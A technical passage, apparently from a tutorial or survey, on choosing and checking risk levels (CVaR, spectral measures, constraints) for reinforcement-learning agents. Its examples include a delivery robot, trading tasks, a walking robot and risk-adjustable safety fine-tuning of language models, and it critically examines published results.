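P(choose a) is proportional to exp(β · CVaR_alpha(a))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices and looks for the alpha that makes the product largest, along with six other parameters. When Gagne and Dayan simulated players with known alphas and estimated them again, the rank correlation was 0.71. That is good enough to sort people roughly by caution, but too weak to set one person's alpha precisely.

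One of their simulations suggests why. A player with an alpha of 1 gave up on a failing option on trial 10, and a player with an alpha of 0.1 gave up on trial 13, so a tenfold difference in alpha delayed a single switch by three trials. The search for each person's alpha also had a lower limit of 0.1, so it could not assign anyone a lower, more cautious value. Gagne and Dayan did not show that a person's alpha carries over to other kinds of choice.

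Repeated choices between the same two options cannot separate α from β. If an owner takes the slow route on three trips out of four, α = 0.5 with β = 0.086 and α = 0.1 with β = 0.0076 fit the data equally well. To estimate both parameters, the designer needs choices between several different gambles.

The usual error in this procedure is mistaking something else for an attitude to risk. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many different reward functions produce identical behaviour, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model omits. An owner who always takes the slow route may have an alpha below 0.82. But she could also be risk-neutral and either count a crash as a loss of more than 1,360 or believe its probability is above 1.33%. The driving studies have the same weakness,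 because a participant who merely overestimated how often the leading car braked would look risk-averse. A designer should therefore settle the rewards and tell people the probabilities before inferring an alpha.

The choices that would reveal the most about a person's attitude to risk may also be dangerous. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that people may refuse to take part if the experiment exposes them to very high risk.

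Di Castro and colleagues extract a risk function from simulations instead of from people. For their gambler, they record how far each simulated return is from its mean, along with the known probability of ruin from that starting point. They then fit a curve to these pairs:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + b(x - c)²)

where x is the return minus its mean. The average of f is the new risk measure, and it is not coherent. The curve is highest at x = c and falls on both sides, so a shortfall well below c counts as less risky than one near c. This does little harm in the gambler's game, where a player close to ruin has little left to lose, but in a task with rare large losses it would reward the agent for making them larger. The method also needs a known probability of ruin to fit the curve to, so it cannot discover how much risk an owner will tolerate.

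### Working back from a loss

A designer can borrow the idea of a deposit from Majumdar and Pavone and ask the owner how much money she would have to set aside before sending the robot down the short route. If her answer is D, policy A's CVaR should equal -D. For any D between 64 and 1,000, this gives

alpha = 10.4 / (40 + D)

so an owner who would set aside 300 has an alpha of about 0.031. The procedure requires the return distribution of a policy she understands, with a reliable estimate of its tail.

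D is an average over the tail, so it does not limit the loss, and a crash still costs 1,000. If the owner could not survive any loss above 300, she would need the worst-case measure or a constraint. Errors in the distribution also cause errors in alpha. If the true crash probability is 0.5% instead of 1%, the same deposit implies an alpha of 0.015, half the earlier figure.

### Stating a probability limit as a constraint

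Some tolerances are limits and not trade-offs. An owner who wants at most one crash in 200 trips may not accept a second crash for any amount of extra income. An alpha represents this badly, because a risk-adjusted value lets a large enough gain make up for any finite loss, except when alpha is so small that the gain lies outside the tail. A constraint states the limit directly:

maximise E[Z] subject to P(Z < -500) ≤ 0.005

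Here a crash is the only way to lose more than 500. If the agent can choose a route at random, it will take the short route on half of its trips, which gives a crash probability of exactly 0.5% and a mean return of 81.8. An owner who doesn't want the agent to choose routes at random has to rule that out separately.

Many training algorithms need a single objective instead of a constraint. Di Castro and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

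objective = mean return - k · (max(0, risk - limit))²

As k grows, the solution approaches that of the constrained problem. For the robot, the crash probability is 0.005 + 180/k when k is at least 36,000. That is 0.68% when k is 100,000 and about 0.52% when k is a million, so the robot always slightly exceeds the limit. The designer can compensate by setting the limit in the formula a little below the real one.

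Another option is to require that CVaR at 0.005 be at least -500. Any policy that meets this requirement also meets the probability limit, because if more than 0.5% of outcomes were below -500, the average of the worst 0.5% would also be below -500. But the CVaR requirement is stricter. If both used 1% instead of 0.5%, policy A would meet the probability limit exactly but fail the CVaR requirement, since its CVaR at 0.01 is -1000.

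A common mistake is to set a risk limit over the wrong period. If the probability of a crash is 1% per trip, the chance of at least one crash in 100 independent trips is 63%. An owner who wants at most a 1% chance of a crash in a year of 1,000 trips needs a limit of about 1 in 100,000 per trip.

### Searching over levels

In the last procedure, the designer trains an agent at each of several alpha levels, runs each one for many episodes and shows the owner the results in familiar terms, such as average earnings and crashes per thousand trips. She picks the results she likes best, without having to think about gambles, and the designer uses the alpha that produced them.

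Training a separate agent for every level takes a lot of computation, which is one reason Liu and colleagues made their language model adjustable. They show that its error at intermediate levels depends partly on the widest gap between adjacent training levels. They also note that alpha affects training nonlinearly, especially when alpha is small. For example, Policy A's CVaR falls much further from alpha 0.05 to 0.025 than from 0.9 to 0.5. The designer should therefore place training levels closer together at low alphas.

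Many alpha levels can lead to the same behaviour. For example, an owner's preference for the results of the slow route is consistent with an alpha of either 0.8 or 0.05. The designer can narrow the range by adding test routes with different returns.

Too few test episodes can also mislead her. If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, about 90% of 1,000-episode tests will not contain one, and the most reckless agent may then have the best results.

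## Checking that the trained agent has the intended risk profile

After choosing a risk measure and its level, a designer still has to check whether the trained agent follows them. Training often falls short of its objective, and a brief test can miss the failure because it contains few of the episodes that most affect the risk measure.

### How much of the tail a test contains

An estimate of CVaR at 0.01 from 1,000 episodes is the average of only the worst 10. Policy A, the delivery robot's short route, has a true CVaR of -1000 at this level, and a test with 10 crashes gives that estimate. But about one test in five has seven crashes or fewer. With seven, the worst 10 episodes include three delays, and the estimate is -688.

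Tests with more than ten crashes don't make up for this, because the estimate can't fall below -1000. The estimate averages about -870 over many tests. Estimates of CVaR from samples are generally too optimistic, because the first section's formula uses the threshold η that gives the highest value, and a threshold fitted to a sample does at least as well on that sample as the true threshold would.

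Rarer events may not appear at all:

| Probability of a disaster per episode | Chance that 1,000 episodes contain none | Disaster-free episodes needed to rule out this probability with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |

A designer with a simulator can use importance sampling, which means making rare conditions more common and then correcting the estimate for the change. Suppose crashes happen only on icy days, which make up 2% of days, and the robot crashes on half of them. If the simulator makes 20% of days icy and each icy day counts for a tenth as much, 1,000 episodes contain about 100 crashes instead of 10. The error in the estimated crash probability then falls by about two thirds. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based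 policy gradients*, point out that the designer has to know which conditions to make more common, and that this is hard in a complex system. For example, making icy days more common does not help if a software fault causes the crashes.

Logs of past trips are of limited use for testing the agent, because a different policy usually produced them. For example, a cautious driver's log contains little evidence about what happens at high speed. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* lists this mismatch between policies among the main difficulties of learning from fixed data, and it affects testing too.

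### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Insurers and hydrologists have long had to estimate losses and floods larger than any on record. Their usual tool is extreme-value theory, which infers the far tail from the shape of the nearer one. Davar and colleagues apply its peaks-over-threshold method to CVaR. In terms of returns, the designer picks a threshold u on the bad side of the distribution, records how far each worse return falls below it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to these shortfalls. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a thicker tail. For levels further out than the threshold,

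CVaR_alpha(Z) ≈ u - (σ / (1 - ξ)) · (1 + (s^ξ - 1) / ξ)

where s is the probability of a return below u, divided by alpha. A theorem from the 1970s justifies the curve. For a wide class of distributions, the shortfalls approach this shape as the threshold moves further into the tail.

The table applies the formula to an invented agent with 10% of its returns below u = 0 and a scale of σ = 50. The row for ξ = 0 uses the formula's limit, u - σ(1 + log s).

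| Shape ξ | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -85 | -165 | -280 |
| 0.2 | -109 | -245 | -535 |
| 0.4 | -150 | -398 | -1,189 |

A test of 1,000 episodes would give about 100 shortfalls, so the standard error of ξ would be roughly 0.12. With that error, the designer could not reliably tell neighbouring rows apart, even though their estimates at 0.001 differ by a factor of about two. Extrapolation gives a better estimate than a handful of extreme episodes, but it is still very uncertain.

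If the threshold u is too close to the middle of the distribution, the curve may not fit the shortfalls, but if it is too far out, few shortfalls remain and the estimates become unstable. Davar and colleagues automate the choice by testing the fit at 20 thresholds, which leave between 21% and 2% of the sample in the tail. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, their program goes back to averaging the worst outcomes.

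Extrapolated CVaR was tested inside a training algorithm. In an artificial task whose tail followed the Pareto curve exactly, only four of 2,000 episodes fell in the worst 0.2%. Training with the extrapolated CVaR approached the best policy faster than training with the average of the worst outcomes, especially when the tail was thick. In a more realistic task, the agent had sold a stock option and had to decide how much of one risk to hedge. The best share for CVaR at 0.001 was about 0.60, estimated from a million simulated price paths. With only 1,000 paths per training step, extrapolation again gave much smaller errors, but neither method settled on the best share, because both are biased in finite samples.

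The assumption most likely to fail for an agent is that the worst outcomes are more extreme versions of the moderately bad ones. This is plausible for trading losses, but not for the robot. If it completes 1,000 trips under policy A without a crash, the sample contains only returns of 40 and 100, and no curve fitted to delays can predict a crash at -1000. The designer needs tests that provoke failures of a different kind, such as crashes.

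### Scoring forecasts of risk

Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to forecast the risk in each situation. Choosing between two critics requires a scoring rule, which penalises a forecast according to the outcome that follows. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value a lower average penalty than any other forecast. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a rule, and VaR is elicitable too. For VaR at a level of 0.05, a suitable rule adds a penalty of 0.95 for each point by which the forecast exceeds the return and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short.

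CVaR is not elicitable, which means that no scoring rule gives the correct forecast the lowest average penalty for every distribution of returns. Suppose a robot's return is always 0 on dry days, while on wet days it is -10 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. Its CVaR at level 0.5, the average of the worst half of its returns, is 0 on both kinds of day. A rule that worked for both would give a forecast of 0 the lowest average penalty on each kind of day, and so also over a year in which half the days are wet. But in the worst half of that year's returns, a quarter are -10 and the rest are 0, so the year's CVaR is -2.5 and the rule favours the wrong forecast.

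The solution is to score forecasts of VaR and CVaR together. Coache and colleagues set out the family of rules that do this and use a logarithmic one to train their critic. If every return is smaller in size than some number C, a simpler member of the family, rewritten for returns, is

credit = η - (1/alpha)(η - z)⁺

penalty = c²/2 - (C + c) · credit

where η is the forecast of VaR, c is the forecast of CVaR and z is the return that follows. The average credit is highest when η is the true quantile, and it then equals CVaR. The average penalty is lowest when c equals that average credit, so the correct pair of forecasts wins.

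Suppose two critics for policy A at alpha = 0.5 both forecast a VaR of 100, but one correctly forecasts a CVaR of 67.2 and the other gives the mean, 83.6, instead. The correct critic's penalty is lower by 134.5 on average, but a single crash changes the comparison by tens of thousands of points. A valid scoring rule makes the comparison fair, but because data about the tail are limited, it would still take about 2,900 episodes for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

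Spectral measures other than the mean are not elicitable on their own either. Coache and colleagues explain that a mixture of finitely many CVaRs becomes elicitable when the forecaster also gives the quantile at each CVaR's level. A designer can approximate a smooth spectrum, such as the exponential one, with a mixture of this kind.

None of this prevents a designer from comparing two agents by CVaR. That only requires an estimate from each agent's own episodes.

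### Scoring every agent under every measure

The most informative test is to train agents under several measures and score every agent under every measure. The designer trains each agent several times with different random seeds, then runs them all on the same new episodes so that none benefits from easier conditions. The agent trained under a given measure should score highest, or nearly highest, on that measure.

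All the scores must refer to the same random quantity. In *Burning RED*, for example, Rojas and Lee (2024) train agents on the CVaR of the reward at a single step of a task that never ends. An agent could do well by that measure and still suffer long runs of moderate losses, which would appear only in a score for the total reward over a longer period.

Moghimi and Ku ran this kind of test on their method for static spectral measures. In their trading task, the agent buys and sells an asset whose price tends to return to its long-run average. It trades over ten steps, paying a cost for each trade and a penalty for anything it still holds at the end. The table shows average scores and the standard deviation across seeds.

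| Trained to maximise | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 | Equal mix of mean and CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.04 | -1.36 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | -0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | -0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.02 |
| Equal mix | 1.11 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | -0.68 ± 0.19 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
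| Exponential, k = 4 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | -0.37 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.03 |
| Dual power, ν = 2 | 1.01 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.02 | -0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |

The choice of measure clearly affected what the agents learned. Of the six agents, the one trained on the mean has the highest mean, and the one trained on CVaR at 0.2 has the best tail. These gaps are many times larger than the spread across seeds. The test distinguishes agents trained on similar objectives less well. On CVaR at 0.5, every agent except the one trained on the mean scores between 0.21 and 0.28, and the exponential agent slightly outscores the equal-mix agent on the equal mix.

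The table also shows that mean return falls as the training objective becomes more risk-averse. Compared with the mean-trained agent, the equal-mix agent has a mean return 0.32 lower and a CVaR at 0.2 that is 0.68 higher. Training on CVaR at 0.2 instead of the equal mix lowers mean return by another 0.55 and raises CVaR by only 0.47.

The paper's table does not include an agent that never trades. According to the task's reward formula, such an agent earns exactly 0 in every episode if it starts with no holdings, as in the paper's worked example. Its CVaR at 0.2 is therefore 0, which is better than the score of every trained agent in the comparison, including those trained on that measure. The agent that scores -0.21 is the most cautious of the six, but it has not found the most cautious policy available. A designer should include simple baselines, because comparing trained agents only with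 each other cannot reveal a failure they all share.

An agent's risk profile depends on the training algorithm as well as the measure. Moghimi and Ku also trained a standard risk-neutral agent that learns quantiles. Its mean was 1.40, almost the same as the 1.43 in the table, but its CVaR at 0.2 was -1.76 instead of -1.36. Another algorithm reapplied CVaR at every step, a shortcut that may be optimal for neither a static nor a nested measure. At a level of 0.2, it had the best tail of all the trained agents, at -0.17, but its mean was only 0.40. At 0.5, it scored 0.14 on its own measure, about half the static agent's score. A method with a known theoretical flaw can still do well on a particular task, so the designer has to test it on the intended task.

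The second task, a version of the Lunar Lander game with random wind, gave a stranger result. The agent fires a spacecraft's engines to guide it to a landing pad. The agent loses 100 points for crashing and earns a 100-point bonus for landing safely.

| Trained to maximise | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.36 ± 12.85 | 10.17 ± 14.07 | -8.07 ± 17.36 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 23.25 ± 12.58 | 4.12 ± 12.64 | -12.26 ± 11.67 |
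| CVaR at 0.2 | 22.28 ± 12.66 | 3.37 ± 13.09 | -13.51 ± 14.54 |
| Equal mix of mean and CVaR at 0.2 | 31.70 ± 11.21 | 14.17 ± 13.46 | -2.85 ± 20.63 |

The agent trained on CVaR at 0.2 has the lowest score in every column, including the one for CVaR at 0.2, and the equal-mix agent has the highest. However, the spreads are too large for a firm conclusion. With five seeds per agent, the difference of 10.66 between these two agents on CVaR at 0.2 is slightly smaller than its standard error. If the spreads stayed the same, a difference of this size would reach two standard errors with about 23 seeds per agent.

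### Blindness to success

If the lander result is real, the likely explanation is blindness to success, which Moghimi and Ku give as one cause of the problem. CVaR ignores outcomes above its cut-off, so an agent that starts out failing most of the time may get no credit for its first successes.

A simplified lander shows the effect. It returns 100 if it lands and -100 if it crashes.

| Chance of landing | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 | Equal mix |
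|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -80 | -100 | -90 |
| 50% | 0 | -100 | -50 |
| 80% | 60 | -100 | -20 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three objectives are highest when the agent lands every time. As the chance of landing rises from 10% to 80%, the mean and the mix rise too, but CVaR at 0.2 stays at -100 because the worst fifth of episodes are still all crashes. Over that range, an agent trained on CVaR alone that improves by small steps gets no signal that its policy is getting better.

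Giving the mean some weight is therefore a sensible remedy, and it may explain why the equal-mix agent did best. Moghimi and Ku did not isolate this cause, though, and they also mention approximation errors in the networks and the randomness of the task. Adding the mean also changes the agent's objective. In the trading task, the equal-mix agent had a much worse tail than the agent trained on CVaR at 0.2. If the owner wants CVaR at 0.2, the designer can start with the mean and make the objective more cautious as training proceeds. Greenberg and colleagues proposed a remedy of this kind.

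### What scores by the mean can show

An older, widely cited comparison used average scores instead. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues trained agents with several weightings on six Atari games. The CPW(0.71) agent scored close to the risk-neutral agent, and a risk-seeking Wang agent did clearly worse than the neutral one on three games. Two cautious agents did much better than the neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of them, which used CVaR at 0.1, did somewhat worse than the neutral one on Qbert and Space Invaders.

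These results are weak evidence about risk tolerance. No policy has a higher mean score than the one that maximises it, so a cautious agent can score higher on average only if the neutral agent has not learned its own task perfectly. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may serve as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which leads to more points in many games. Caution would then be a useful training aid even for a risk-neutral designer. A risk-averse designer would accept a lower average in exchange for a better tail, but a table of averages shows only the loss in the average, not the gain in the tail. The agents also applied a fixed weighting at every step, so their labels do not describe an objective for the whole game.

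Later comparisons have moved towards scoring agents by the measure they are meant to maximise. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, the 2025 follow-up by Moghimi and Ku, reports that agents trained on static spectral measures consistently outperform those from existing risk-sensitive methods, whether they learn by acting or from fixed data. As in the earlier paper, the method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable. Rawat compared an agent with an exact benchmark for stock ordering in 2026, and a designer can do the same by first running the training program on a version of the task small enough to solve exactly.

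Even a perfect score under the intended measure shows only that the agent pursues that measure. The owner still has to judge from the outcomes or the agent's choices whether the measure suits her.

### Testing the agent's choices directly

An agent's choices can show its attitude to risk without a long wait for disasters. In Moghimi and Ku's option-trading task, the agent decides when to cash in an option whose value may rise or fall. When they lowered alpha from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.2, the agent cashed in sooner, as a more cautious trader would.

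For the delivery robot, the designer can vary the payment for the slow route and record the point at which the agent switches to it. At alpha = 0.5 the short route is worth 67.2, so the agent should take the slow route only when it pays more than that. If the agent switches at a payment of s, it is acting as if

alpha = 16.4 / (100 - s)

for any s of at least -64. An agent that switches at 60 has an effective alpha of 0.41, so it is somewhat more cautious than the designer intended. The test needs only a few dozen decisions and no crashes, although the agent must have met enough crashes in training to learn how likely they are. If the agent has a static objective, the designer should run the test at the start of an episode, before good or bad luck has changed the effective level.

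The designer can give the agent the same gambles that the owner answered, including an even chance and a rare large loss, and check whether the agent switches at the same points as the owner. The check needs several gambles because one switching point, whether the agent's or the owner's, cannot identify the whole weighting curve.

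## Working without a single fixed level

The procedures described so far give one alpha level for every user, place and day. But the delivery robot's customers differ in how much loss they can bear, and a level that suits dry pavements may not suit icy ones. Some recent methods let the user set the level, have a program choose it based on results, or change it on a schedule. Another method drops the level and requires the agent to improve on a reference policy across the whole distribution of outcomes.

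### A level the user can set

Liu and colleagues trained a language model that takes alpha as an input along with the prompt. During training, the program draws an alpha for each prompt, and the model learns to maximise CVaR at that level. They credit the idea to earlier work in robotics, including a 2021 navigation system whose training randomly varied the CVaR or CPW parameter.

Alpha acts on the model's attention parameters, which control how the model uses other words when it processes each word. The model stores five sets of adjustments to these parameters, and a small extra network turns alpha into weights for mixing the five. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters, and training takes 8% longer than for a model with one fixed level.

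Liu and colleagues trained the model at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and they repeated the tests on models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows Pythia-70M's scores on a task that measures how harmless its answers are. Higher scores are better, and they typically vary by about 0.2 between training runs.

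| Model | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.4 | CVaR at 0.6 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, set to the tested level | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Trained separately at the tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Before fine-tuning | -2.83 | -2.66 | -2.60 | -2.38 |

The adjustable model scored within 0.04 of models trained separately for each level. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the separately trained models' answers better in only 52% to 56% of comparisons on this task. Blending the outputs of two models with fixed levels on either side of the target takes fewer resources, but scored only 7.20 at a level of 0.2.

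But the model fixed at 0.1 does almost as well as the adjustable one at every level, and it beats the model fixed at 0.9 even at 0.8. A user would gain almost nothing from being able to change the level on this task or on a second one, which scores toxicity. The adjustable model scored visibly higher only on the third task, writing positive film reviews, where it scored 0.90 to 0.79 at level 0.8, and that difference is smaller than its standard error.

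An adjustable level is useful only if more caution makes the output worse in some other way. Liu and colleagues expect caution to reduce helpfulness and diversity, but their three tasks score only sentiment, toxicity and harm. The results show that one model can cover a range of levels, but not that users need the range. The range also stops at 0.1, although the paper cites energy applications that use levels from 0.1 down to 0.01.

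Liu and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of choosing alpha, and they know of no generally accepted procedure in any field that uses CVaR. Regulation usually fixes the level, or analysts compare the results of several candidates. Liu and colleagues also warn that someone could misuse the setting by raising alpha to make a model less careful. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend limiting users to a tested range and logging their choices. A developer who follows this advice has to choose three values instead of one, since she needs a default and both ends of the range.

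### Choosing the level by results

A robot can also try several levels and keep the one that works best. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, did this with a four-legged walking robot. They first trained policies in a simulator at five values of alpha, from 0.05 to 0.75, along with a risk-neutral policy. Each cautious policy maximises its mean return subject to a lower limit on CVaR. The program keeps moving this limit towards the policy's current VaR rather than using a stated tolerance. Since CVaR cannot exceed VaR, the constraint keeps pushing the tail upwards.

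No single level was best in all eight simulated environments, each of which differed from the training one. The policy with an alpha of 0.05 did best on rough ground, under random pushes, and with delayed commands or drifting sensors. In the last two cases, its mean and CVaR were almost twice those of the risk-neutral policy. An alpha of 0.25 did best when the friction varied or the sensor readings were out of date, and the risk-neutral policy did best on a slope and with altered motor settings.

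To choose a level for unknown terrain, Zeng and Dixit used a multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly picks among options with unknown returns. It tries each policy once, then runs whichever has the highest upper confidence bound, which is the policy's average return so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the policy gets more trials and is larger if its returns vary more. If two policies have the same average and number of trials, the bandit therefore picks the one with more variable returns, although a cautious owner would prefer the steadier one.

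Three policies were tested on a real robot. One test used artificial turf as grass, with soft cones hidden underneath. A trial on the turf succeeded if the robot followed its commands for 80 seconds without falling.

| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Reward per second | Bandit's final probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | alpha = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Flat | alpha = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0 |
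| Flat | risk-neutral | 100% | 1.35 | 1 |
| Ramp | alpha = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ramp | alpha = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 1 |
| Ramp | risk-neutral | 30% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Grass | alpha = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Grass | alpha = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Grass | risk-neutral | 55% | 1.09 | 0.47 |

On flat ground and the ramp, the bandit settled on one policy within about two minutes. The ramp was the method's best case because the policy with the highest reward also succeeded most often. The most cautious policy sometimes failed to climb at all.

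On grass, the bandit ruled out the policy that kept the robot on its feet most often. With 15 trials per policy, that policy's 25-point lead in success rate is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. But the bandit would have dropped the policy even if the lead were certain, because it compares only average rewards. Zeng and Dixit concede that their method doesn't account for this kind of risk or favour safer policies with lower average rewards.

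Whether average return is a good way to choose the level of caution depends on what the caution is for. Zeng and Dixit mainly wanted to protect the robot against differences between the simulator and the real world. Average return on the real terrain is a reasonable test of that protection, since a policy trained for bad conditions should earn more when conditions are bad. But if an owner would accept a lower average return in exchange for fewer disasters, the bandit works against that goal because it chooses by average return.

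The delivery robot is an example of such a conflict. A bandit that chooses between the short and slow routes will eventually settle on the short one, just as an agent with no risk measure would. The bandit can learn how often the robot crashes only by letting it crash, and until the first crash, the short route looks better than it is, averaging about 94.5 instead of 83.6. There is a 60% chance that the first 50 trips on that route include no crash.

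A bandit could instead compare policies by CVaR, but it would need many more trials because only the worst returns would count. Someone would also have to choose alpha, which the bandit was supposed to do.

### A level that follows a schedule

*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) studies how well a learner can adapt when both the environment and the risk level change over time. The risk level follows a schedule that the designer supplies, whereas the level of an agent with a static objective shifts without anyone planning it.

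In each round, the learner makes a decision, such as setting a price, and sees a few samples of the resulting cost. Its regret is the CVaR of its cost minus the CVaR of the best decision for that round, added up over all T rounds. If the learner can also see how the sampled costs would respond to small changes in its decision, the regret grows no faster than

T^(2/3) · (V_level + V_cost)^(1/3) + T^(1 - a/2)

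apart from constants and logarithms. V_level is the sum of all changes in alpha from one round to the next, V_cost measures the total change in the environment in the same way, and a describes how quickly the number of samples per round grows.

If alpha moves once from 0.1 to 0.5, suddenly or gradually, V_level is 0.4. The average regret per round then shrinks as T grows, provided the environment also changes slowly and samples are plentiful. If alpha instead switches between 0.1 and 0.5 every round, V_level grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks. The bound is therefore more useful for a risk level that changes with the seasons than for one that changes from street to street.

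The sample requirement is also demanding. With a fixed number of samples per round, a is 0 and the average regret need not vanish. If the number in round t grows like t^(2/3), or about 100 samples in round 1,000, the second term is no larger than the first. Faster growth doesn't improve the rate.

V_level weights all changes in alpha equally, even though CVaR is usually far more sensitive to changes at low levels, as it is for the robot's short route. The bound accounts for this by multiplying V_level by a constant proportional to 1/alpha², where alpha is the lowest level on the schedule. A schedule that goes down to 0.01 instead of 0.1 therefore makes that part of the bound a hundred times larger.

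The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the decision, which is rarely true of neural networks.

The analysis takes the schedule of risk levels as given, and the simulation shows how easily a schedule can go wrong. Wang and colleagues simulated parking prices over 500 rounds. After round 200, the target occupancy rose from 65% to 70% and alpha rose from 0.5 to 0.8, a change they describe as more conservative. That is true under their first formula for CVaR, which averages the worst fraction 1 - alpha of costs. But they derive their algorithm from another formula, which averages the worst fraction alpha, and under that formula raising alpha makes the learner less cautious. The simulated prices approached the optimum for the given levels, but that doesn't show whether the levels were right for the car park.

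### Requiring improvement over a reference policy

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from a comparison that needs no risk level. First-order stochastic dominance compares two return distributions quantile by quantile. Policy P dominates policy Q if

q_P(u) ≥ q_Q(u) for every u between 0 and 1

where q_P(u) and q_Q(u) are the u-quantiles of their returns. In other words, P is never more likely than Q to end up at or below any given return. Spectral measures never give a quantile negative weight, so if P dominates Q, they all give P at least as high a value. The same holds for VaR and for the human weighting curve.

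Spectral measures are all mixtures of CVaRs, so every one of them rates P at least as high as the alternative whenever P's CVaR is at least as high at every level. This condition is second-order stochastic dominance, which is weaker than first-order dominance.

Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked by dominance. The robot's short route has higher quantiles than the slow route above u = 0.10 (100 instead of 80) and lower quantiles below it. Neither route dominates the other, so dominance cannot settle the choice for which the owner wanted a risk measure.

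#### The training objective

The method builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 technique for fine-tuning language models. Safe RLHF uses one model, trained on human comparisons, to score how helpful a response is, and a separate model to score how harmful it is. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm below a limit.

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average harm with a comparison against a reference policy, which is the language model before this stage of training. With harm scores reversed so that higher is better, their constraint is

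∫₀¹ φ(u) · (q_new(u) - q_ref(u))⁺ du ≥ κ

where φ is a risk spectrum chosen by the designer and κ is the required improvement. The left side, called the gain here, adds up the quantiles at which the new policy is better. Quantiles at which it is worse count as zero.

Swapping the two policies in the integral gives the loss, which adds up the quantiles that have become worse. The paper proves that the change in the spectral measure ρ is the difference between the two:

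ρ(new) - ρ(ref) = gain - loss

Its claim of "universal" control over spectral measures is based on this identity, which holds for every spectrum. But the constraint limits only the gain. The spectral measure is sure to improve by κ only if the loss is zero, which is true for every spectrum only if the new policy dominates the reference.

#### Whether the tail can get worse

The constraint allows the tail to get worse while the middle improves. Suppose the slow route is the reference, the short route is the new policy, and every quantile has the same weight. The gain is 0.90 × 20 = 18, so the short route satisfies the constraint if κ is 10. If a crash returned minus a million, the loss would rise from 14.4 to about 10,000, but the short route would still satisfy the constraint because the gain would still be 18 and the constraint places no limit on the loss.

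Putting all the weight on the worst tenth excludes the short route, because none of the quantiles in that tenth improve. But the same failure can still occur within the tail. Suppose the reference policy returns 40 in its worst tenth of episodes. A new policy returns 80 in nine tenths of those episodes and crashes in the rest, returning -1000. Its gain is 36, which is enough, but its CVaR at 0.1 falls from 40 to -28.

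Chittepu and colleagues write that the loss typically approaches zero as training converges, but they don't report the loss separately. The constraint itself doesn't push the loss down. Apart from a small smoothing term, a quantile that is worse than the reference's contributes nothing to the training signal until it reaches the reference's level. Limiting the loss directly would match the goal better, since a loss of zero at every quantile is dominance.

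The training signal also doesn't depend on how bad the worst responses are. Each response receives a bonus equal to a multiplier times the total weight of the improved quantiles that it reaches or exceeds, so a response below all of these quantiles receives zero, however harmful it is. In the method of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, every further point below the threshold reduces a response's credit by 1/alpha. An exact version of the dominance method would divide by the probability density, giving sparse parts of the tail more influence. Chittepu and colleagues leave this factor out because they don't know the density.

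#### Results on two safety tests

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, using human comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. They set κ to 10 and trained a Safe RLHF model with a matching limit on average harm. For BeaverTails prompts, the table shows the share of responses that the harm model rated safe. For HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, it shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each model's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

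| Spectrum in the constraint | Safe on BeaverTails | Wins on HarmBench | Losses on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.1 | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Dual power, ν = 3 | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential, k = 3 | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
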